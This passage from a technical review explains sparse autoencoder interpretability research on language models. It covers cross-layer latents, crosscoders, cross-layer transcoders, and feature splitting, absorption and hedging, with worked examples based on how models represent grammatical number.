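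The three similarities suggest where a latent came from. If only the match in the earlier residual stream is close, the layer probably passed the information on unchanged. If only the match in the attention or MLP output is close, the information is probably new. If both the earlier residual stream and one of the layer's outputs contain a close match, the layer may have amplified or altered existing information.

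To validate this, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma-2-2b on ordinary web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code, and recorded which predecessors were active whenever a latent was. The latents' origins changed with depth. Up to about layer 5, the pattern was unsettled, and many latents had no active predecessor. It was fairly stable from layers 6 to 15. From layer 16, more and more latents came from the residual stream alone, and after layer 18 fewer came from the MLP alone. So the later layers mostly carry existing information forward and introduce fewer new latents than the middle layers.

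Active predecessors in the attention output were rare. This is surprising because phenomena like agreement depend on attention. Laptev and colleagues had to train their own SAEs for attention and suspect these may be partly responsible, although SAEs for Llama showed a somewhat similar pattern. They also sampled tokens at random, and few tokens in ordinary text come just before a verb that is separated from its subject.

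### Crosscoders: one dictionary for many layers

Matching finds duplicates only after training. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a way to avoid them from the start. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the vectors from several layers at once and rebuilds all of them. With xˡ for the vector after layer l, the activations are:

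z = ReLU(E¹x¹ + E²x² + … + a)

Each latent has a single activation but a separate decoder direction dᵢˡ for every layer, and the crosscoder rebuilds each layer's vector from the same activations:

x̂ˡ = bˡ + z₁d₁ˡ + z₂d₂ˡ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction errors of all the layers plus a penalty:

L = Σₗ ‖xˡ − x̂ˡ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ (‖dᵢ¹‖ + ‖dᵢ²‖ + …)

Directions may differ in length here, and a length near zero means that the latent contributes almost nothing to that layer. The penalty is summed over layers, so one latent that spans 18 layers incurs the same penalty as 18 equally strong latents that span one layer each. The incentive to merge duplicates therefore comes from the limited size of the dictionary, since merging frees latents for other uses.

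Lindsey and colleagues use an invented example to show how a crosscoder could need fewer latents than separate SAEs. Two properties are present in five successive layers, and a third, computed from the first two, is present in the last three of those layers. The first two might be "noun" and "final s", and the third "plural noun". Separate SAEs would have 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 latents for these properties, whereas an ideal crosscoder would have three.

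In experiments they describe as preliminary, they used a model with 18 layers. With the same total number of latents, a crosscoder achieved a much lower loss than 18 separate SAEs, so the layers must share much of their structure. But when the training budget was large, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss. It also needed far fewer active latents to describe the whole model's activity on a token. Part of this difference comes from how latents are counted, because a latent that contributes to all 18 layers counts once in a crosscoder, while its counterparts in 18 separate SAEs count 18 times.

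The lengths of a latent's decoder directions show how strongly it is present in each layer. Most latents peaked in one layer and weakened on both sides of it, sometimes abruptly but more often gradually. Many had substantial decoder lengths in most or even all layers. The team also trained crosscoders whose latents could span only a limited window of neighbouring layers. As they widened this window from one layer to all 18, the loss changed fairly steadily, and there was no point at which widening it stopped helping. So there seems to be no typical number of layers for which information persists.

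Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent's direction drifted considerably across layers, even where the latent remained strong, though it was much more stable than chance would predict. If layers merely passed the plural along the residual stream, its direction would stay the same. In a related experiment on the vectors before and after a single MLP, latents present in both often had quite different directions in each. The model must therefore rewrite some of its information along new directions while keeping its meaning.

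This drift would make it harder for any method to match latents by direction. A plural latent that turned a little in each layer might match its counterparts in adjacent layers but not the one ten layers later. Such turning could partly explain the limit of about five layers in Gemma, although the two studies used different models.

Crosscoders treat latents as the same if they fire on the same tokens, which risks merging distinct linguistic categories. In "The dogs", the token "dogs" is a plural noun and also leads the model to predict a plural verb. A crosscoder could combine both kinds of information in one latent whose direction changes with depth. Sentences like "the dogs that the cat sees" separate the two, because the model again predicts a plural verb after "sees", which is not a plural noun. Whether the crosscoder learns two latents depends on how common such sentences are in its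 training text.

The experiment on a single MLP also produced an example of transformation. One latent that appeared only in the MLP's output fired on words for uniqueness, such as "special", "particular" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents that each fired on one of these words in particular contexts. A latent for a grammatical category could arise in the same way, from latents for individual words before an MLP. The category would then have its own latent in one layer but not in the layer before it.

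### Can several layers share one computation?

Lindsey and colleagues developed crosscoders partly to address cross-layer superposition, their term for work split across layers. If a computation needs fewer steps than the model has layers, two neighbouring layers can work on it almost in parallel, each contributing part of the result. The gradual rise of many latents over several layers fits this idea. But the same rise would occur if one layer produced the information and later layers amplified it, and the researchers say they would need to trace the computation to tell the difference.

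Where an SAE is placed affects whether one latent can cover a whole phenomenon. If layer 5 contributes the regular plurals and layer 6 the irregular ones, neither layer's MLP output contains the whole category. The residual stream after layer 6 contains both contributions, because it adds up the outputs of the layers before it. An SAE trained there could have one latent that covers all plurals, if the two layers write along similar directions. A single latent may therefore represent the result even when no single layer does the whole computation.

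### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder describes which information is present in which layers, but not how the model computes it. A transcoder addresses that question by predicting the output of an MLP from its input, using sparse latents in place of the MLP's neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended this to cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output of layer l is:

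ŷˡ = D¹→ˡ z¹ + D²→ˡ z² + … + Dˡ→ˡ zˡ

where zᵏ holds the activations of the latents that read layer k, and Dᵏ→ˡ holds the directions they write into layer l. If the MLPs in layers 4 to 9 all amplify the same information, a single latent that reads layer 4 can account for all six contributions.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the resulting circuits for the 18-layer model, the path from the input tokens to the predicted token averaged 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had a separate transcoder. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a chain of seven latents for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version replaced with latents in layer 1.

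However, some steps in such a chain are not duplicates. With separate transcoders, the Copenhagen latents activated a latent for Denmark, and latents for the city and the country then reinforced each other. The shorter circuit from the cross-layer version shows none of these interactions, so it is wrong if the model really works this way.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that the problem can be systematic. In a toy model with a known circuit, cross-layer transcoders replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single-step ones that gave the same results. The paper traces this partly to widely used sparsity penalties. The penalty in *Circuit Tracing* depends on the length of a latent's concatenated decoder directions. If a latent writes a direction of length 1 into each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2, whereas the crosscoder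 penalty would add the four lengths to get 4. The *Circuit Tracing* penalty therefore rises less when a latent writes to additional layers than when new latents activate there.

Such a shortcut could hide a grammatical category. Suppose a model uses "dogs" to infer "plural", then uses "plural" to predict "are". A cross-layer transcoder might connect a latent for "dogs" directly to "are", and another for "cats" directly to "are", without any latent for the plural. A researcher might then conclude that the model treats each noun separately, although the model does use the plural as an intermediate step.

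Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely their reconstruction follows the real model by making the same change in both. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. Their circuits also take the attention patterns as given, so they can show that the grammatical number of a distant subject reaches the verb, but not how the model selected that noun as the subject.

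### Does syntax come before meaning?

The idea that language models process grammar in stages is older than SAEs. For *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick trained probes on the layers of BERT, a Google model that reads a sentence in both directions at once. They estimated how deep in the model each kind of information became available. On average, parts of speech came first, followed by syntactic structure, names, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over many.

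The order was only an average, and the study described sentences in which the model revised an early decision about a word after determining its role. In 2022, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the probing evidence and concluded that it did not firmly support dividing BERT into such stages. Probes also detect where information is readable, and the residual stream can keep it readable long after the layer that computed it. A similar objection applies to the four stages that Jing and colleagues found in Llama, because those stages are based on which latents are most prominent.

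The latents that fire most often suggest a different sequence, at least in models that predict the next token. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* follows latents that fire on more than a tenth of all tokens through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2b:

| Layers | Number of frequently active latents | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Brief spikes just above the threshold | Word class, position in the sentence or paragraph |
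| 5–23 | Stable | Position at first, then the current topic or idea |
| 24–25 | Rising | The next token's first letter, how certain the prediction is |

The study also compared the spaces that the most frequently active latents span in different layers. Layers 0 to 4 shared much of this space, as did layers 10 to 22, but the last few layers differed from both groups. In the last layer, a fifth of the frequently active latents promoted or suppressed tokens that begin with a particular letter. The sequence therefore runs from structure to content to output, rather than ending with the most abstract meaning.

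The early spikes consist largely of latents related to parts of speech, but the paper attributes the fluctuations to differences between the trained SAEs, so the spikes may not show that word class matters most in the first five layers. The numbers that Balagansky and colleagues list for the same family of SAEs support this explanation. The SAEs for layers 0, 1, 2 and 4 activate over 100 latents per token, compared with about 70 to 80 in most later layers, and an SAE that activates more latents will tend to have more that fire often. The SAE for layer 25 also activates 116, which could explain part of the rise at the end, but the SAE for layer 24 activates only 73.

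Single latents and the full pattern of activation can also track different properties of a text. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small independent study, compared texts that express the same content in different forms, such as a calculation in symbols and in words. The latents most specific to a text mostly followed its form. Versions of the same content shared on average only 15% of these latents in GPT-2 small and 18% in Gemma-2-9b. But the full activation patterns were more similar for texts on the same topic. This grouping by topic appeared in all four layers examined in GPT-2 but only in the last of the four examined in Gemma. All of these layers were in the second half of each model, so the study can't show where information about form or topic first appears.

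### Why ablating the right latent can have little effect

Removing information from one place may have little effect if it is also stored elsewhere. For example, a latent that signals an upcoming plural verb may be active on "sees" in "the dogs that the cat sees". If researchers ablate it there after layer 3, attention in layer 4 can copy the grammatical number from "dogs" again. Ablating the latent on every token would prevent this only if the same latent also carried the number on "dogs". Even then, a later MLP might use other latents or the SAE's reconstruction error to restore the lost information.

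Laptev and colleagues measured a version of this effect within single layers. They chose active latents in layers 6, 12 and 18 of Gemma-2-2b and removed one matched predecessor at a time from the residual stream before the layer, the attention output or the MLP output. They then calculated how far the latent's activation fell:

activation change = 1 − (new activation / old activation)

A value of 1 means that the latent switched off, and 0 means that its activation did not change. Removing a predecessor had a greater effect when it was the only one active. Otherwise, the other active predecessors maintained part of the latent's activation. A weak effect from a single ablation therefore does not rule out a causal link.

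This experiment shows that latents can have several sources, but not that later layers respond to the damage. Thomas McGrath, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues demonstrated such a response on factual prompts in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often compensated by contributing more to the answer. Suppose that one layer normally adds 2.0 to the logit of the right token and a later layer adds 0.5. If the later layer's contribution rises to 1.7 when the earlier layer is ablated, the logit falls by only 0.8, which understates the earlier layer's normal contribution by more than half. They ablated whole attention layers during factual recall, so their results don't show how strongly models compensate for losing one grammatical latent.

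One response is to intervene in several layers at once, as Laptev and colleagues did with topics. Starting from ten latents for scientific concepts in Gemma-2-2b, they traced related latents through the other layers and weakened them during text generation. This worked better than weakening only the original ten, judged by how well the topic disappeared while the text stayed coherent. Weakening latents in all layers up to a given point also worked better than weakening those in one layer. When they strengthened a topic instead, intervening in more layers made it more prominent but could make the text less coherent.

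The same method could improve the tests of grammatical latents. In LinguaLens, ablation had little effect on the past tense and on similes, but Jing and colleagues intervened on the latents for each phenomenon in only one layer. Ablating the matched latents in all layers would show whether copies in other layers had hidden the effect. The control edits would have to cover the same layers, because any edit repeated in 32 layers is likely to do some damage.

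## Why does one category break into several latents?

Some of the extra latents are copies in other layers, but a category often has several latents within a single layer. The plural has about eight in Pythia-70M's embeddings, and adjectives have about eighty in one layer of Llama-3-8B. The model may treat the parts of the category differently, or the category may cover things that have little in common. The SAE may also have divided something that the model represents as one. The last cause is the best understood, because it follows from the loss that SAEs minimise.

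### How latents split as dictionaries grow

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for the way broad latents divide as dictionaries grow. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a layer 0 SAE for Gemma-2-2b, with about 16,000 latents, in which one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained probes on one latent, then two, and so on, and counted any rise in F1 score above 0.03 as a split. Adding a second latent raised the F1 score for "starts with L" by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01. They found more splits in SAEs with fewer active latents per token.

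A split like this is easy to recognise and does little harm. The two letters look different, so two latents may describe the tokens better than one, and the category itself should arguably be divided.

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) followed latents across dictionary sizes by training SAEs with 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 latents on a four-layer model of children's stories. The small dictionaries often had latents for broad concepts, which split into special cases in the larger ones. The paper also cites Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented something new. The rest covered much the same concepts as before with fewer active latents.

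There are two ways to interpret this. The model may have many similar directions, which a small dictionary has to merge and a large one can separate. Or the model may have a few general directions, and the large dictionary may have room for latents that represent their combinations. Suppose a small dictionary has one latent for "plural" and one for "person", and both fire on "workers". A larger dictionary can add a latent for "plural person" and activate only that one on "workers". Bussmann and colleagues call this feature composition, and give the example of a single latent for "red triangle" in place of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Both interpretations predict more latents in larger dictionaries, so we can't use that growth to choose between them.

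### Why sparsity silences a general latent

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general latent survives but stops firing on some of its instances. A small example shows why training favours this. Let p be a direction of length 1 for "plural", and let h be another, at right angles to p, that is present only on plural nouns for people. The vector for "lamps" then contains p, and the vector for "workers" contains p + h. An SAE with two latents can rebuild p + h perfectly in two ways:

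| Latents for "workers" | Active latents | L1 sum |
|---|---|---|
| One for p and one for h, each at 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One for the combined direction p + h | 1 | 1.41 |

The second sum is 1.41 because p + h has length √2 and decoder directions have length 1. Both options reconstruct the input equally well, so the sparsity penalty favours the second. The encoder can produce the second option by changing the plural latent's template from p to p − h. The latent's activation is then still 1 on "lamps", but it is 0 on "workers" because the two parts cancel.

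If plural nouns for people make up 30% of all plurals, the plural latent's recall falls to 70%. Its precision is unaffected, and every plural can still be identified by checking both latents. The average L1 sum per plural noun falls from 1.30 to 1.12. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for decoder directions of any length, where the sum for "workers" falls from 2 to 1.

Partial absorption also pays. Suppose that the second latent takes over a share δ of p, so that its direction is h + δp and the plural latent fires at only 1 − δ. The L1 sum is then:

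(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so training rewards a move towards absorption from the start.

The saving is proportional to how often the specific case occurs, so common words are likely exceptions. This matters for grammar because many irregular plurals are common words, such as "people", "men" and "children". If each had its own latent, a general plural latent might not fire on them, and a researcher might conclude that the model handles irregular plurals separately. The Arabic script latent, which does not fire on "al-", may be a similar case.

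Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy experiment with four known properties and an SAE with four latents. When the properties occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the latent for the general property went silent whenever the specific one was present. They then let the strength of the general property vary:

| General property | Specific property | General latent | Specific latent |
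|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific latent now contributes about 0.78 of the general property by itself, and the general latent supplies only what is missing.

My "workers" example is simplified, because "worker" also refers to a person, so h would normally occur on singular nouns too. In another toy experiment, the specific property occurred without the general one 5% of the time. Absorption was much weaker, and the general latent activated at 0.67 when both properties were present. For a property like "person", which is common in the singular, a separate latent for the combination seems more likely than full absorption.

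The researchers also found absorption with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents instead of applying an L1 penalty, so the penalty is not the only cause. Under that limit, an SAE that needs one latent for "workers" instead of two can use another latent to reconstruct something else.

### Measuring absorption with first letters

To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a general property whose instances they can list without dispute. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2b a few words with their first letters, then a new word such as "dog", and the model had to supply "D". This property concerns spelling rather than grammar, but it has the structure absorption requires, because every instance of "short" is also an instance of "starts with S".

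In one SAE for layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent's decoder direction is only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "S" direction as latent 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much of the "S" direction. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but ablating it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "S" direction from it. So the word's first letter was still available to the model even though latent 6510 did not fire.

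Their absorption rate counts such cases automatically. For each letter, they identify the main latent, or several if the letter has split. They then look for words that a probe on the full activation classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. A word counts as absorbed if ablating one other latent has a clearly larger effect than ablating any other, and that latent's direction has some similarity to the probe's:

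absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe recognises 100 words with "S", the main latent misses 20 of them, and 12 of those 20 meet the conditions. The absorption rate is then 12%, and the remaining eight misses have some other cause. The measure is deliberately cautious and leaves out words on which the main latent still fires weakly, as well as words for which several latents share the letter's direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents on the word no longer affects the answer.

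Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that Google had published for Gemma-2-2b. Absorption rates, which the paper plots but doesn't list, were higher in SAEs with about 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active per token. The rates showed no clear pattern across layers. Smaller sets of SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B also had absorption.

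A small dictionary with many active latents would not fully solve this problem. In Gemma, the main latents in SAEs with many active latents had high recall and low precision, while those in very sparse SAEs had the reverse. The best F1 scores came with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though no setting matched the probe. These ranges are averages over letters, and for rare letters such as "z", the sparsest SAEs did best. A dictionary contains latents for thousands of properties that vary widely in frequency, so no single setting can suit all of them.

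Absorption also affects causal tests. The researchers tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another letter. This worked better with the smaller dictionaries, but even with the best SAEs it succeeded completely on some words and not at all on others. Likewise, an average effect of 50% for a plural latent could mean that the latent has half the full effect on the verb after every noun, or the full effect after half of the nouns and none after the rest.

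Newer studies measure absorption without ablation, so they can cover the last layers too. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. It counts full absorption when the main latents are practically zero and another latent contributes at least 40% of the direction. A second score measures partial absorption. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts, which are closer to what a linguist would need. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the absorption score from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, and again finds an association between having few active latents and high absorption. These scores measure how much of a category has moved to other latents, but they require a good probe for the category.

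### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Using a smaller dictionary causes a different problem. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues show that when an SAE has no room for two related properties, it tends to mix some of the second into the latent for the first. They call this hedging, and it comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

Suppose the dictionary in the plural example has room for only one latent. If its direction is exactly p, it reconstructs "lamps" perfectly but misses h on the 30% of plurals that refer to people, so its average squared error is 0.30. A latent with the direction p + 0.37h reduces the error to 0.19, the lowest possible for one latent if we ignore the SAE's constant vector. Minimising the loss therefore produces a direction that represents neither property correctly.

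| Dictionary | Plural latent fires on | Its decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| One latent per property | All plurals | p |
| Room for both, with absorption | All plurals except those for people | p |
| Room for only one, with hedging | All plurals | p + 0.37h |

In this example, hedging does not affect precision or recall, but it spoils the causal test. Activating the latent on "lamp" would make the noun plural and also add some of the direction for people. The latent would fire more strongly on "workers" (1.29) than on "lamps" (0.94), so a list of its strongest activations might contain only words for people.

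Chanin and colleagues obtained the same pattern in a toy SAE with a single latent. The specific property was present in 20% of the cases where the general one was. The latent's similarity to the specific property was about a quarter of its similarity to the general one, and the calculation above gives 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent the mixing, because the latent already fired only where the general property was present. A strong penalty could prevent it when the two properties were merely correlated.

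Properties that tend to exclude each other also cause hedging, but with the opposite sign. In the toy model, the latent for one property included a negative amount of the other. Word classes are an obvious candidate in grammar, since a word used as a noun in a sentence is not also a verb there. A noun latent in a small dictionary might therefore also push the model away from verbs.

To test for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and kept training it. If an old latent had been mixing in a property that now has its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should change along the new latent's direction. They compared this change with the change along random directions, using a copy of the SAE that had the same extra training but no new latents. In Gemma-2-2b, the number of active latents affected hedging much less than dictionary size did. Hedging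 was far more severe in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, and it declined as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Making a dictionary smaller to avoid absorption therefore makes hedging worse.

A strong sparsity penalty can also replace specific latents with a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family of concepts, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear", when k members are present at once. They use "absorption" for the collapse of the whole family into one shared direction, which is nearly the reverse of the plural example. Using a latent for each member costs λk, where λ is the penalty per active latent. Using only the shared latent costs λ plus a reconstruction error of α²k, where α is the size of what distinguishes each member. The shared latent is cheaper when:

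λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two members and 0.375 for three. The formula predicted the transition to within 15% in all 30 synthetic settings the researchers tried. But with k = 1 there is no threshold, because the general and specific options each use one latent, and only the specific latent avoids the error. A noun is usually only one kind of plural at a time, so this result gives no reason to expect a single plural latent to replace several specific ones.

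### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs address absorption by making it costly. Their loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all the nested groups of latents:

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents. Bussmann and colleagues either fix the group sizes in advance or draw new ones at random for each batch.

In the plural example, suppose that the plural latent is in the small group and the second latent is only in the full dictionary. If the plural latent fires on "workers", the small group rebuilds p and misses h, for a squared error of 1. If absorption silences it, the small group rebuilds nothing and the error is 2. With an L1 penalty of weight λ on both groups, the total costs are:

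| | Small group | Full dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural latent fires | 1 + λ | 2λ | 1 + 3λ |
| Plural latent is absorbed | 2 | 1.41λ | 2 + 1.41λ |

Absorption now lowers the loss only if the sparsity weight λ exceeds 0.63, whereas in an ordinary SAE it does so for any λ above zero. The toy experiments on absorption used a λ of 0.00003.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which some properties occurred only together with more general ones. The ordinary SAE's general latents stopped firing when a specific property was present, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true structure almost perfectly. The problem also appeared in their model of children's stories. In an ordinary SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which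 had its own latent. Someone who saw only the larger SAE might think that the model didn't treat Lily as a female name.

When they compared SAEs with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAEs had significantly less absorption but left slightly more of the activations unexplained, a drawback they describe as minor. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found that their Matryoshka SAEs for Pythia-70M reconstructed activations slightly less well than their TopK SAEs. But the Matryoshka SAEs had only a quarter as many latents, so the difference may not be due to the nesting.

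Matryoshka SAEs have not yet produced one latent per grammatical category. The eight plural latents in Pythia's embeddings come from a Matryoshka SAE. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* also used Matryoshka SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, and they isolated violations no better than a TopK SAE did for GPT-2. If absorption were the main reason for that failure, Matryoshka SAEs should have helped, although differences between the models could have hidden an improvement.

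Hedging may be part of the explanation. The small inner groups act as very narrow SAEs, so their latents are especially prone to mixing properties. According to the hedging study, Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Giving the inner groups less weight can improve the balance, as the part-of-speech probes suggested, but it removes neither problem. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents in every training run.

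Other methods change the SAE's training input and leave the list of latents flat. Absorption depends on properties that regularly occur together, so *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) disrupts these patterns in the text. This consistently reduced absorption in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2b. *Tree SAE* (2026) instead builds a hierarchy into the dictionary, which suits categories such as "noun" and "plural noun". Both studies rely on general tests of SAEs, and the first-letter task in *Tree SAE* can't show whether a grammatical category would still split into several latents.

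### Did the SAE or the model make the split?

The most useful evidence is whether later layers process the latents differently. Suppose an SAE has one latent for plural people and another for plural objects. If the model has a single plural direction and the SAE has combined it with "person" in one latent and "object" in the other, the latents should have the same effect on the verb but different effects on the topic of the text. If the model has two kinds of plural, the latents' effects on the verb should differ too, for example because different attention heads use them.

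A difference in overall effects is therefore not enough to show that the model uses more than one plural direction, since the part of each latent that represents people or objects also has effects. The experiment on "short" suggests how to separate these from the effects of plurality. Researchers could estimate a common plural direction from pairs like "worker" and "workers" or "lamp" and "lamps", remove it from both latents, and patch what remains. If neither latent then affects the verb, they share one plural direction and the SAE made the split. If each still shifts the verb after its own nouns, the model probably uses more than one plural direction. The pairs must include nouns for both people and objects, or the estimated direction would also partly represent one of those categories.

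As a second check, researchers could swap the latents, adding the object latent to "worker" and the people latent to "lamp", with strengths chosen so that each adds the same amount of the plural direction. If the verb changes as much as it does with the matching latent, the later layers treat the two latents as interchangeable for number.

Solinsky and Pakhomov used a rougher version of this idea in their circuit diagrams, where they grouped latents on the same token and in the same part of a layer if the latents shared more than 60% of their connections. The two first-layer plural latents with almost identical effects are the clearest candidates for a split made by the SAE. But Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that similar directions do not prove this, because an MLP can respond differently to two directions that are close together. One would have to determine whether the MLP's weights do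 so, and the researchers know of no procedure for that yet.

A test on the decoder directions would be easier but weaker. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work that trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If the same method found one common part in all of Pythia's plural latents, each latent would probably combine the plural with something else. This would show what the latents have in common, but not whether the model uses it.

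For number, the evidence so far mostly suggests that the SAE causes the split. In Pythia-1b, a single direction in one attention head carried nearly all of the number information that the head passed to the verb. That result comes from a different model, and it doesn't show whether the plural already has a single representation at the noun or only gains one when attention copies it.

Some splits seem to come from the model. Pythia-70M has a plural-verb latent in the attention output of its fifth layer that it uses only when other words separate the subject from the verb. The same layer's MLP has the latent, described earlier, that follows the noun inside the relative clause. The two latents come from separately trained SAEs, so they can't be one latent that an SAE split in two. They also respond to different nouns in the same sentence, which is a difference in grammar and not just in how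 the SAEs represent it.

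## Is a single latent the right unit for a linguistic category?

Tests of whether the SAE or the model split a category assume that a latent is a sensible unit to compare with a grammatical category. Several studies give reasons to doubt this. An SAE learns different latents when its dictionary size or random seed changes. SAEs trained on untrained networks yield latents that seem almost as easy to interpret as those from trained networks, and ordinary probes usually detect known categories at least as well as latents do. Some information may also need several dimensions, in which case no single latent could represent it.

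### Latents that consist of other latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs can produce a unique and complete list of indivisible units. To test for completeness, they trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction improved if a latent carried information the smaller SAE lacked, and got worse if the combined SAE was representing the same information twice.

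Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 fires on the phrase "make sure". Where it fires, reconstruction error is higher than elsewhere by 0.59 in the smaller SAE and by 0.29 in the larger one. So if an SAE has no latent for the passive, a larger SAE for the same layer might have one.

To test whether latents are indivisible, the team trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them per direction. It divided the "Einstein" latent mentioned earlier, as well as a latent for rugby, whose parts were sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with "R". Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked that latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also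 resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which suggests that latents in large dictionaries often combine several from smaller ones, as in the earlier example of "plural person".

The decomposition is far from complete, explaining only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The second SAE also has to use few latents at a time, so its parts aren't guaranteed to be indivisible either. Still, Leask and colleagues sensibly conclude that, in practice, no dictionary size is right for every purpose. A claim such as "the plural has eight latents" means little unless the reader knows which dictionary was used.

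### Training the same SAE twice

Latents can change even if the dictionary size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximise the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

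By this definition, two SAEs with 32,768 latents for an MLP in Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,072 latents for an MLP in Llama-3-8B shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained from different seeds for the Pythia model, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One Pythia SAE had a latent for adverbs of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", and its match in a second SAE was almost identical (0.97). But the first SAE also had a latent for definite articles and other words common in legal language, and its match was poor (0.27) and responded to punctuation and short connecting words. Someone who trained only the second SAE would probably have found the adverb latent but missed the one for legal language.

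SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs. Overlap between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Bondielli and colleagues found their groups of part-of-speech latents in an SAE for Llama-3-8B with 131,072 latents, as many as the one Paulo and Belrose tested. If it is equally unstable, most of the 498 selected latents would have no counterpart in another run, though other latents might predict the tags just as well. Repeating the analysis with a second seed would show whether the group sizes are stable.

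A category can be stable even when the overlap is low. Suppose one SAE has a latent with the direction p + h, where p stands for "plural" and h for "person", and another has p + g, where g stands for "animal". If p, h and g are orthogonal unit vectors, the two latents have a cosine similarity of 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5. Both contain the full plural direction, but they would count as different latents in the study.

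The matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between neighbouring layers may partly reflect the SAEs' shared starting weights. Google's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that the SAEs Google published for Gemma 2 all started from the same random seed.

### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

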